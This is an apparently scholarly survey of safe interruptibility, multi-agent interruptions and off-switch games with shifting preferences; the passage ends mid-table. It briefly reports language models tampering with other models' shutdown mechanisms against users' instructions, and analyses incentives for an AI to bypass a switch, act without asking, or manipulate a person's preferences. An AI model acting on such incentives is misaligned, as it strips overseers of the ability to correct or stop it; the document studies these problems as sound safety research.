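A short test can expose any false model that makes the agent lose reward. If the model's plan earns at least ε less than the best plan, the model must either overestimate the reward from its own plan by at least ε/2 or underestimate the reward from the best plan by at least ε/2. Otherwise the best plan would be less than ε better, because the model's plan is the one with the highest predicted reward. Following the plan whose reward the model gets wrong will therefore produce an observation that contradicts the model. This happens within a fixed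 number of steps, H, because discounting makes later rewards too small to explain the error. With a discount of 0.5 and ε = 0.2, H is 5. In the corridor, one crossing is enough to contradict the false model.

The agent doesn't know which test to run, so it has to hit on one by chance. Suppose that its final model keeps costing it more than ε on a steady share of steps. At each such step k, the agent runs the right test if it starts a burst, picks the right H actions from the m available each time, and escapes interruption throughout. Even if an interruption is always due, the probability of this is about

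1/(2√k) × (1/m)^H × (1/log k)^H.

Since H is fixed, the last factor eventually shrinks more slowly than k^(−1/4), so the whole expression shrinks no faster than k^(−3/4). Its sum over all the steps where the model makes the agent lose more than ε in reward is infinite, so with probability 1 the agent eventually runs the test and drops the model. This contradicts the assumption that the agent keeps this model forever. The final model therefore can't make the agent lose more than ε on a steady share of steps, however small ε is. The agent also loses reward during the bursts, but they take up a shrinking share of its time (about 0.7 per cent at the millionth step), so the average gap goes to 0.

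This can take an extremely long time. At the millionth step, with two actions and a five-step test, the probability of starting a successful test is about one in 64,000 without interruptions and about one in 32 billion if an interruption is always due.

### What may change

The proof does not require a fixed kernel. It allows exogenous change, such as the corridor closing on even days, and endogenous change, such as the floor wearing out a little with each crossing. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, the agent receives a reward of 1 for correctly declaring the number of the current time step "prime" or "composite". A short program generates the right answers, even though they keep changing.

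Each model on the agent's list covers every day, unlike an entry in a Q-table with the day number added to the state. If a model makes a wrong prediction on day 17, the agent also stops relying on it for day 18.

Stationarity is still a premise, but it now applies to the program that generates the world instead of the kernel. A fixed program can include a sudden change, such as a corridor that is open until day 1,000 and closed afterwards. But if no program generates the changes, the models on the list can keep failing one after another, and the agent may never settle on one. The first step of the proof then fails.

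As with Q-learning, everything the operator does to the world has to follow from the program, except using the button.

Even when the program exists, the agent may take a very long time to reach it. If the list goes from shortest to longest, a 100-bit program can have about 10^30 others ahead of it. The theorem gives no upper bound on the reward the agent loses before then.

### Chance, computability and rare mistakes

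Lattimore and Hutter defend the restriction to computable worlds with the hypothesis that a computer could simulate the universe, possibly with random noise. Orseau and Armstrong's theorem doesn't cover worlds with such noise. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, no finite series of tosses strictly contradicts the model of a fair coin, so an agent that keeps the first uncontradicted model could keep the fair-coin model forever.

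Agents for worlds with chance weigh their models by probability. Cohen and colleagues review three that are asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones. One uses Thompson sampling. It draws a model at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that model for a while, then draws again. The true model never loses all its probability, so the agent keeps coming back to it. To show that the agent is safely interruptible, one would also have to prove that it learns enough when interruptions cut its trials short and it obeys them more and more often. Raising compliance slowly enough might be sufficient, since the definition leaves the schedule open, but the optimality theorems alone do not establish this.

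The agent in the theorem is also impossible to build. For any computable agent that doesn't randomise, there is a program that calculates the agent's next action and gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The agent always receives 0, though it could have received 1 every time. Lattimore and Hutter use this to prove that no such agent is even weakly optimal in all deterministic computable worlds.

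Whether a deterministic policy can be weakly optimal also depends on the discount. Orseau and Armstrong use a constant discount, so the agent always plans about equally far ahead. Lattimore and Hutter also consider a discount under which an agent at time t gives half its weight to rewards after time 2t. To test a plan properly, such an agent would have to explore for about as long as it has already run. They prove that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is even weakly optimal under this discount.

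The theorem gives only the weak form of safe interruptibility because the bursts of random behaviour keep recurring. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic agent can be strongly optimal under any computable discount. In their example, "up" earns 0.5 and "down" earns 0, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" many times in a row. But in another world that looks the same to this agent, one long run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent never discovers this and gets 0.5 where at least 0.75 was available. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents Inq, an agent that explores at random when it expects to learn enough. Inq is strongly optimal if its horizon stays bounded, but it is not computable either.

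A weakly optimal agent can also miss changes that become rarer. Suppose a door to a large reward opens briefly at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The probability that one of the agent's bursts coincides with an opening falls so fast that the expected number of coincidences is finite, so the agent may never go through. Because the agent looks only a bounded distance ahead, the missed reward widens the gap only just before each opening, and the average gap still goes to 0.

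### Traps

Both forms of optimality measure how well an agent does from its current situation onward. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better there. They consider this unavoidable for learning algorithms in worlds where some mistakes are permanent.

Cohen and colleagues assume that no course of action in the true world brings close to the maximum reward forever. They prove that, for any event, a strongly optimal agent then either eventually causes it or reaches a point after which it has no recognisable opportunity to do so. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or becomes "incapacitated", much as a person who can't reach anything dangerous has lost most of their ordinary abilities.

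Their proof starts with an agent that stops trying some course of action. Some computable world matches the agent's experience so far but gives maximum reward forever after one more try. An agent that is optimal in every computable world can't ignore this possibility, so it has to keep trying everything it repeatedly gets the chance to try. If each try has at least a fixed probability of destroying the agent, its probability of surviving n separate tries falls to 0 as n grows. Cohen and colleagues prove the same for weakly optimal agents when the opportunities arise on a steady share of steps.

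Their theorem is about agents that are optimal in stochastic worlds too, and nobody has proved that Orseau and Armstrong's agent is one. But that agent's random bursts put it in the same danger, even when an operator can interrupt it. Suppose a robot spends one step in a hundred at the edge of a cliff, where one of its two actions takes it over, and the operator always tries to interrupt it there. At time t the robot is in a burst with probability of about log t / (2√t), ignores the interruption with probability 1/log t, and then picks the fatal action half the time. The probability of a fall is therefore about 1/(4√t) for each step at the edge. Over the first million steps the expected number of falls is about five, so the robot has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving. After a fall, the definition of optimality compares the robot with the best policy available from the bottom of the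 cliff.

The operator could keep the robot safe if it always obeyed at the edge. But the robot would then fail the definition in any world where a great reward lay beyond the edge, because it would never learn that the reward was there. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk is too high, and propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor.

### Other learners on the list

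The program that generates the world may include other agents, as long as they are computable and deterministic. They can learn and change their behaviour, because a program for a learner is still a fixed program. But Orseau and Armstrong's agent is itself uncomputable, so a world containing a second copy of it is not among the worlds the first agent considers possible.

Game theorists know a version of this difficulty as the grain of truth problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in a repeated game learn to play approximately a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by switching strategy alone, if each acts optimally on beliefs that give some probability to what the others actually do. It is easy to find a small set of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who hold beliefs about that set, but hard to find a large one. In the repeated prisoner's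 dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, one such small set contains all the strategies that cooperate until some chosen date, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best response is always another strategy in the set, but this stops being true if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.

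*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs a much larger set using a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether some program, possibly itself, outputs 1 with a probability above a given number. The oracle answers at random when a fixed answer would lead to a contradiction. For example, a program could query which output it is more likely to give and then give the other, and the random answers make each output have probability one half. The resulting set contains every computable environment, including stochastic ones, and the optimal agents for environments in the set. An agent's list can therefore include other agents as capable as itself.

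The oracle is not computable. A program can approximate it ever more closely, but cannot compute how close the approximation is. Bayesian agents can still fail if they don't know which game they are playing. In matching pennies, one player wins when two coins match and the other when they differ. Leike and colleagues give each player a prior that makes any departure from a set routine look disastrous. One player then repeats heads, heads, tails forever while the other always plays heads, although either could do better by changing. Agents that use Thompson sampling explore enough to avoid this, and after enough time each is very likely to be playing a nearly best response to the others. Such responses need not be desirable, and Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that two such agents may both end up defecting in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

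In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, write that the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. They also find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. These convergence theorems are about agents that nobody interrupts. Extending them to interruptible agents would require showing that each agent still explores enough as its compliance rises, while learning about others that are also being interrupted.

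## Interruptibility among agents that learn from one another

Interruptions are harder to analyse when several agents learn at once, because each agent's kernel changes as the others learn, even if the joint kernel stays fixed. Suppose two robots share a corridor that is too narrow for both. A robot that tries to cross gets a reward of 1 if the other is sweeping and 0 if the other is also crossing, while sweeping always gives 0.7. If the second robot crosses on a random 10 per cent of days, crossing gives the first an average reward of 0.9, so the first should cross. If the second learns to cross on 60 per cent of days, that average falls to 0.4, and the first should sweep.

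According to the survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), this kind of change differs from random noise because it comes from the other agents' learning. The second robot may be crossing more because the first was often sweeping, so each robot helps cause the changes it then has to learn about. An earlier survey, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), explains that convergence proofs for single agents no longer apply, because they assume that an agent's next state and reward depend only on the current state and its own action. Except in a few special cases, an agent that learns as if it were alone may never settle on a policy, although such agents often do well in practice.

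### Two cars on a narrow road

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of what interruptions can do in this setting. Adam and Bob each ride in a self-driving car that keeps learning. Each car gains reward for arriving quickly and loses reward for driving too close to the car in front. Adam is in front, and the road is too narrow for Bob to pass. Without interruptions, the cars learn to drive fast with a large gap between them.

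Now suppose that Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, while Bob never intervenes. Adam doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he is afraid of a collision. His braking slows both cars, so Bob's car earns more reward by following closely, despite the small penalty, and it learns to do so. Later, Adam's car is going too fast on a snowy road. His brakes work, but he is afraid to use them because Bob's car is close behind.

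Giving each car a safely interruptible single-agent algorithm does not prevent this. Nobody interrupts Bob's car, so its algorithm has no interruptions to disregard. In its data, the traffic ahead slows down less often when the gap is small, and Q-learning is designed to pick up such regularities. A malicious Adam could even brake on purpose to teach Bob's car a dangerous habit. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore look for a guarantee that holds even if the operators interrupt in the worst possible way.

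### A definition without optimality

The single-agent definition compares an agent with the optimal policy. When agents share an environment, each agent's optimal policy depends on the policies of the others, and learners often fail to reach a Nash equilibrium even in simple games. El Mhamdi and colleagues drop optimality and define dynamic safe interruptibility by two conditions, which must hold for every rule about when to interrupt and every interruption policy.

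The exploration condition requires that some schedule of compliance probabilities θ_t rises to 1 while the agents still try every action in every state infinitely often. The independence condition is about a single update. If Q_t stands for the tables of all the agents at time t, then for each agent i, state s and action a,

P(Q_{t+1}^(i) = q | Q_t, s, a, θ) = P(Q_{t+1}^(i) = q | Q_t, s, a).

Given the tables, the state and the action, what agent i learns from the step does not depend on the probability that agents obey interruptions. Any tables at which learning would settle are therefore the same with or without interruptions.

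*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the single-agent guarantee as asymptotic and specific to certain algorithms. The independence condition is also specific to certain algorithms, but it applies to every update.

A referee for NIPS (2017), the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, asked in a published report whether either definition implies the other. Neither does, as two examples show. An agent that explores but never changes its table satisfies both new conditions, although it never learns its task. Conversely, a Q-learner could subtract a penalty for each interruption during its first thousand steps and learn normally after that. It would still converge to the optimal values, as the original definition requires, but its early updates would depend on θ.

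### How slowly a group explores

In the worst case, operators try to interrupt every agent at every step. A combination of actions that neither the agents' tables nor their interruption policies favour then occurs only if all m agents ignore their interruptions and explore. This has probability ε^m (1 − θ)^m, multiplied by the chance that the exploring agents pick that combination.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the agents still explore enough if ε and 1 − θ both fall in proportion to 1/log t. The probabilities then sum to infinity for any number of agents, but each soon becomes tiny. With two actions per agent and both constants of proportionality set to 1, the probability at the millionth step is about one in 380 for a given action by a single agent, one in 146,000 for a given combination of two agents' actions, and one in eight trillion for a given combination of five agents' actions.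 El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that operators will rarely interrupt so often, and that faster schedules may be enough in practice.

They also give a schedule in which ε and 1 − θ fall like one over the mth root of n, the number of visits to a state. This is too fast, because ε^m (1 − θ)^m is then proportional to 1/n², which has a finite sum. Using the 2m-th root instead makes the product proportional to 1/n, which has an infinite sum. For a single agent, this is the square-root schedule that Orseau and Armstrong proved sufficient.

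### Agents that see the joint action

A joint action learner observes every agent's action and keeps a separate entry for each combination of actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such learners satisfy both conditions if exploration is slow enough and their learning rule is neutral. A rule is neutral if its update does not contain θ and θ affects the recorded data only through the agents' actions. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are neutral, but ordinary Sarsa is not.

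For two agents that take actions a and b in state x, the next table depends on the reward r and the next state y. The probability that it equals q is therefore

Σ_{r,y} P(the update gives q | Q_t, x, a, b, r, y) × P(r, y | x, a, b).

The first factor doesn't contain θ because the rule is neutral, and neither does the second, because the reward and next state depend only on the state and the joint action, whether or not an interruption produced that action. If Bob's car learned this way, it would have separate entries for following closely when Adam's car brakes and when Adam's car doesn't.

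El Mhamdi and colleagues assume that the joint transition and reward functions never change, but the independence condition can still hold if the change is exogenous. Suppose a crew resurfaces the road in spring. The outcome of each joint action is then different in April than in March, but on any given day it still doesn't depend on θ. The agents can also still explore everything if every state remains reachable.

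Changes that the agents themselves cause can break the independence condition. Suppose each crossing wears down the floor of a corridor, and interruptions make the robots sweep instead of cross. The chance of getting across today then depends on how often the robots obeyed interruptions in the past. Adding the wear to the state would restore independence, but the robots could never return to an unworn floor, so they would fail the exploration condition.

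The definition allows exogenous drift because it requires only that interruptions don't affect what the agents learn from each step. Agents can meet it even if their tables are badly out of date.

### Agents that see only their own actions

With ten agents and two actions each, a joint table needs 1,024 entries per state, so designers often use independent learners, which keep entries only for their own actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues use a game with one state and two agents, A and B, to prove that independent Q-learners can fail the independence condition. Each agent plays 0 or 1, and both get a reward of 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. The operators always try to interrupt, making A play 0 and B play 1.

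Suppose B's table currently favours 1, and A plays 0. A gets a reward only if B also plays 0, which requires B to disregard its interruption, explore, and then happen to pick 0. The probability of this is

(ε/2)(1 − θ).

With ε = 0.1, the probability of the same update to A's entry for 0 is 0.05 without interruptions and 0.005 when θ = 0.9, so the update is ten times less likely when the agents obey most interruptions. Off-policy learning protects A from its own interruptions, but not from interruptions of B, which change the rewards A gets for its actions.

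This can mislead both agents. If θ stays at 0.9, B plays 1 at least 90 per cent of the time regardless of the values in its table, so A learns to prefer 1. Interruptions likewise make A play 0 nearly always, so B learns to prefer 0. Each agent has learned the best response to the other's interruptions. If the interruptions then stopped, A would usually play 1 and B would usually play 0, and they would match on only 9.5 per cent of steps until they had relearned, compared with 90.5 per cent for two agents that had settled on the same action without interruptions.

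Earlier work found that independent learners in very simple games end up playing an equilibrium, even though their tables do not converge. El Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that interruptions can destroy even this weaker kind of convergence.

### Discarding interrupted steps

Their fix sends each agent a signal after every step on which any agent was interrupted, and the agents learn only from the other steps. Orseau and Armstrong had warned against deleting interrupted data, citing an example from *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*. Action a is worth γ/3 and action b is worth γ/2, so the agent should choose b. Action a leads at random to either a bad state or a good one. An operator interrupts the agent whenever it reaches the bad state, and the agent deletes the whole episode. The remaining episodes with a all have the good outcome, so a now appears to be worth 2γ/3. The agent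 switches to a and reaches the bad state more often.

The deletion causes bias because it depends on where the action led. In the scheme of El Mhamdi and colleagues, the agents delete single steps, and whether an interruption occurs is decided before any agent acts. That decision may depend on the current state but not on what happens next. If an operator interrupts an agent in the bad state, the agent discards the step it takes from that state but keeps the step that led there.

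To prove that no bias remains, take an agent that plays its own action u in state x, and consider only the steps without interruptions. The probability of a reward r and next state y in these steps is

Σ_a P(r, y | x, a) × P(a | x, u, no interruption, Q),

where the sum runs over every joint action a that includes u. The rules of the game fix the first factor. The second describes how the other agents behave when nobody interrupts them, which is their ordinary policy. So θ drops out again. In the matching game, B plays 0 with probability 0.05 in the steps that remain, whatever the value of θ.

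The agents learn very slowly this way. When m agents face constant interruption, only a share (1 − θ)^m of the steps remains, which is 1 per cent for two agents with θ = 0.9. The agents still explore everything in the limit, because the exploration proof counts only steps on which no agent was interrupted.

Discarding interrupted steps removes only the non-stationarity caused by interruptions. Each agent's environment remains non-stationary because the other agents still learn.

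### What the theorems leave out

All four theorems assume that the agents can see the full state. Suppose there is ice on the road one day in ten, the cars cannot detect it, and Adam always tries to brake when he sees it. With θ = 0.9, his car brakes on nine icy days out of ten. Ice is then present on only about 1.1 per cent of uninterrupted days, compared with 10 per cent of all days. A car that learns from the uninterrupted days will overestimate the value of driving fast.

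Joint action learners and single Q-learners have the same problem, because their entries for driving fast also come mostly from days without ice. In each case, the interruption depends on something that affects the outcome but isn't in the state. This is a serious gap, because El Mhamdi and colleagues describe interruptions as a way for people to respond to situations that the model doesn't include.

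The agents also need information about one another. Joint action learners must see every agent's action, while independent learners need the interruption signal. A NIPS referee pointed out that cars of different brands may not share such signals unless a common standard requires it.

An agent that sees every action still needs a rule for choosing its own. Adam's and Bob's cars have different rewards, so the best action for each depends on what the other does. If an agent predicts the other's actions from the other's past behaviour, it will predict interrupted behaviour, and its choices will depend on θ even if its table does not. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore exclude such agents and suggest extending the independence condition to everything an agent's policy depends on. They mention two neutral rules for agents with conflicting interests, Nash-Q and minimax Q-learning, but these require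 each agent to know the others' tables.

Interruptions may also determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Suppose two cars often meet on a wide road, and they pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. If their passengers often steer right early in training, the entries for keeping right will approach their true value first, and the cars may adopt that convention. The independence condition holds for every update, but the passengers still influence the outcome by changing which updates the cars make. This does no harm if the two conventions are equally good, but if one favours Adam, he can use interruptions to push the cars towards it.

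Most current systems use neural networks instead of tables, so an update for one state can also change the estimates for many others. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect networks to overfit to the states that interruptions push agents into, and suggest training more often on data from long stretches without interruptions. The problem could be worse when a single network trains on every agent's experience, as in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021), because interrupting one agent could then change the estimates that all of them use.

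*How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?* (2017), a press text from El Mhamdi and colleagues' university, EPFL, proposes training shuttle buses in a simulation of the Swiss city of Sion, then installing the trained algorithm in a real vehicle that explores very little. This avoids most of the risky exploration on real roads, but a vehicle that rarely explores will be slow to learn that other drivers have changed their behaviour.

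### Corrigibility in multi-agent games

Recent work on shutdown often considers one agent at a time. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves an impossibility result for a single agent in a decision process with a fixed kernel. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires that an agent not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances. If this requirement covers only requests to the agent itself, it permits what Bob's car does to Adam. Language models have interfered with one another's shutdown more directly. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes models that tampered with shutdown mechanisms to protect other models, and *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* reports such resistance even when it went against users' instructions.

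*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies two agents that can each take action α, take action β, or ask a human to choose for them. It extends the off-switch game, in which an agent unsure what a human wants has a reason to let the human decide. The human follows a fixed strategy, making the best available choice with probability p and the worst otherwise. The agents know p but are unsure which of two games they are playing. The system counts as corrigible if its only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to ask.

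In one of their examples, both agents receive the same payoff:

| First agent, second agent | Payoff in game 1 | Payoff in game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| α, α | 3 | 3 |
| α, β | 4 | 1 |
| β, α | 1 | 4 |
| β, β | 2 | 2 |

If both agents ask, the human can choose any row, so the agents' expected payoff is 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p. If the first agent plays α and only the second asks, the human can choose only between the first two rows, and the expected payoff is 2 + 1.5p when the two games are equally likely. The first agent therefore does better by asking if p is above 2/3. The same threshold applies to each agent whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to ask when p is above 2/3 and for both to play α without asking when it is below.

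Dable-Heath and colleagues also consider agents that are unsure which of two games they are playing. Each agent has a single best action in the first game, while the second is like rock-paper-scissors, where an agent's best action depends on what the other does. For some beliefs about which game it is playing, an agent becomes more likely to ask the human as the human becomes less rational. The system is still corrigible for some combinations of belief and p.

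Dable-Heath and colleagues also analyse a defender that can ask a human for help against an adversary, as in network security. The adversary doesn't know that the defender can ask. If the human is always right, the defender has a reason to ask whenever it is uncertain which action is better. If the human picks at random, asking is never better than the best action the defender could take without asking, and if the human always picks the worse action, the defender never has a reason to ask. They expect defenders to ask less often when there are more actions or adversaries, because the human's answer then gives them less information.

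Dable-Heath and colleagues hold the agents' beliefs, the human's strategy and the payoffs fixed when they calculate the equilibrium, so none of these players learns. In an appendix, they consider agents that update their beliefs after seeing what the human chooses. They hypothesise that such agents would learn the human's preferences and then stop asking, unless the human is perfectly rational. They did not test this, but the payoffs in the table show how it could happen. With p = 0.9, both agents ask when the probability of game 1 is between about 18 and 82 per cent. Above 82 per cent, the first agent plays α without asking. Above 95 per cent, the second also stops asking and plays β.

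Dable-Heath and colleagues suggest limiting how far the agents can move from their initial beliefs. That might keep them asking, but it would also limit how well they can adapt to the people they work for.

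## The off-switch game when preferences move

A safely interruptible agent has no reason to protect or disable its off switch. In the off-switch game, uncertainty about what a person wants gives an AI a positive reason to leave the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced the game with one AI and one human in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), and Dable-Heath and colleagues extended it to two agents.

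### The one-shot game

An AI is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The human knows U, but the AI has only a probability distribution over it, and both receive the same payoff. The AI moves first. It can bypass the switch and act at once, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or defer by announcing the action and waiting. If it defers, the human either lets it act, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

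A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without asking, the AI gets E[U] by acting or 0 by switching itself off. The deference gain is the difference between deferring and the better of these:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This gain is never negative. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both the average of U and 0. The gain is strictly positive if the AI thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

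Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. (The numbers in this example and its variants are invented.) Acting has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring has an expected value of 6, because the human stops the action in the bad cases, so the deference gain is 4.

The argument requires the human's answer to carry information about U. If the human decided by coin toss whether to allow the action, deferring would be worth half of E[U], which is 1 here, and the AI would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a human to lightning, which may also switch a machine off but carries no information about whether it should be off.

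The AI must also be uncertain. If it is sure that U is 10, a perfectly rational human adds nothing and the gain is 0. If the human might wrongly refuse, the gain is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

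For cases in between, they assume that the AI's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and that the human allows the action with probability π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)). Mistakes are then rarer when more is at stake, and a larger β means a less rational human. The deference gain becomes

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the human overrules the AI's best guess. The first term grows with the AI's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's answer responds to U. The second is what the AI would lose if the human overruled it equally often but at random.

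### A preference that changes after the answer

The game does not model the passage of time, so U is the same when the human answers as when the action takes effect. This hardly matters for an action that takes a second, but an AI might ask in March for permission to do something that the person will live with from September, when their preferences may have changed.

Suppose the preference flips with probability q between the answer and the effect, so that +10 becomes −10 or the reverse, and only the later preference counts. This multiplies the average value of each outcome by 1 − 2q, so acting is worth 2(1 − 2q) and deferring is worth 6(1 − 2q). With q = 0.2, these are 1.2 and 3.6. The gain from deferring shrinks from 4 to 2.4, but deferring remains better for any q below one half.

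Other kinds of drift do less to weaken the AI's reason to defer. If the action's value goes up or down by 3 with equal probability after the human answers, acting is still worth 2 and deferring is still worth 6. The AI is now less certain about U, but its reason to defer is no stronger, because the human can't resolve the extra uncertainty either. The advice that a more uncertain AI will defer more therefore applies only to uncertainty that the human's answer would reduce.

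When q is above one half, deferring has a negative expected value if the human decides by what she prefers now, so the AI should switch itself off. But a human who foresees the change can decide by what she expects to prefer later. With q = 0.7, she allows an action she now dislikes, because its expected value is +4 by the time it takes effect, and refuses one she now likes, because its expected value is then −4. She now dislikes the action with probability 0.4, so deferring is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, compared with 0 for switching off and −0.8 for acting.

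This works for any exogenous change in the human's preferences. Let V be the value she expects the action to have later, given everything she knows when she answers. If she allows the action when V is positive, the original argument holds with V in place of U, provided that the AI knows nothing relevant that she doesn't. The one-shot theorem can therefore hold when preferences change, but it requires the human to judge the action by her later preference and to forecast that preference at least as well as the AI does.

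It also matters when the AI asks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI with other sources of information may have an incentive to disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. If the preference is fixed and information is free, doing this is worth 6, the same as asking. If the preference flips with probability q = 0.2, the later preference is favourable with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. Disabling the switch and observing the preference after any flip is then worth 5.6, compared with 3.6 for asking beforehand, because the earlier answer may be out of date. Asking the human after any flip is also worth 5.6. Drift therefore gives the AI a reason to bypass an early, one-time approval, but not a switch that the human can still use when the action takes effect.

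### Change and error

A person who allows something and later dislikes it may have changed her mind, or may have made a mistake. The difference affects whether an AI should ask her. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, model mistakes as Dable-Heath and colleagues later did, with a human who chooses correctly with probability p. In the example, deferring is then worth

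0.6 × p × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − p) × 10 = 10p − 4,

which beats acting only if p is above 0.6. A human who errs 45 per cent of the time makes deferring worth 1.5, so the AI should act without asking and get 2. If her preference instead flips 45 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 0.6 and acting 0.2, so the AI should ask. Errors reduce the value of asking but not that of acting, whereas flips reduce both in the same proportion.

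An AI that assumed fixed preferences would treat every flip in preference as an error. If 45 per cent of this person's answers conflicted with her later preference, it would conclude that she was too unreliable to consult and stop asking, although asking was still the better choice. *The Veto Variable* cites earlier work by Carey for the general problem that an AI with a wrong prior about a person's rationality or values can resist correction even inside the framework meant to prevent such resistance.

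This confusion cannot arise in the model of Wängberg and colleagues, because nothing changes during play. Nature picks the action's value, U, and then whether the human is rational, before the AI moves. The model allows the AI any belief about U, not only a normal distribution, and lets the human's reliability depend on whether U is positive or negative. Five numbers are then enough to determine what the AI should do: the probability that U is positive, the average size of U when it is positive and when it is negative, and the human's reliability in each case.

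*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a related confusion that can arise without any change of mind. If a person has to choose between two options that she can't compare, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and she will look irrational to an AI that assumes she has a complete ranking. The paper's solution is to let people answer that the options are incomparable. In principle, an AI could use that answer to tell indecision from preference drift, but it would also need to know when the person gave each answer.

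*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, an earlier paper by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), includes a stage at which the AI learns. The human first sends a message made up of comparisons, such as preferring a risotto with 6.5 units of butter to one with 3.5. The AI uses these to estimate her utility and how uncertain that estimate is, and then acts, does nothing or defers to her. Benavoli et al. again prove that an AI never has a reason to avoid deferring to a fully rational human, and that it will defer to a less rational one only if it is uncertain what she wants.

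In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, an AI that kept only its single best estimate of the utility, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred, while AIs that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. If asking has a downside, an AI that is certain what the human wants never defers, even to a rational human.

The comparisons and the final decision all concern one utility function, so an old comparison counts as much as a new one. If the person has stopped liking butter since she sent the comparisons, the AI's error bars will be too narrow and centred on her former taste, so it will defer too little. Benavoli and colleagues leave repeated interaction to future work, including whether a person whose choices are noisy would still do best to report them honestly.

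### An AI that foresees the change

An AI may forecast a human's preferences better than she can, especially if it has watched many people go through the same change. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study what happens when the human and the AI each know something the other doesn't. They still assume that the human is rational, that asking her carries no penalty, and that the game has a single step.

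In their main example, an AI helps a person to delete files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, which only the person knows, and the code for the job is either legacy or modern, which only the AI knows. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

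If the AI always asks, the person's best reply is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. If the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the best the pair can do, so an AI that shares the person's goal will sometimes act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational.

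Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to what the human knows, and that it never needs to defer if the human's observations add nothing to what the AI knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI asks a person who sees only the first digit of the version number about both kinds of code. When she can see the whole number, it asks about only one kind. The average payoff for both rises from 1 to 4/3, but she has less control.

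A coming change of preference can be the AI's private information. In the flipping-preference example with q = 0.2, suppose the human likes the action at first with probability 0.4 instead of 0.6, and only the AI knows whether a flip is coming. Always asking is worth 4 × (1 − 0.4) = 2.4. Asking only when no flip is coming, and otherwise acting without asking, is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 on average, so the AI does better by overriding the human exactly when it expects a change of mind.

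The AI could do better by telling the human about every coming flip in her preferences. If she takes these reports into account, deferring is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that can communicate everything it has observed can always defer without loss. Partial communication is less safe, because in some of their games allowing one more message takes the AI from always asking to almost never asking. The human also has to believe the reports, which may be difficult when the AI predicts she will soon want something she now dislikes.

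### An AI that causes the change

All of the changes so far were exogenous. Go back to the original game, where the human likes the action with probability 0.6, and suppose that before asking, the AI can pay a cost k to make sure that she likes it. The payment might be time spent on persuasion, or a series of small steps that get her used to the idea. She then always agrees. Whether this was worthwhile depends on which preference the AI's payoff uses:

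| | Scored by the later preference | Scored by the earlier preference |
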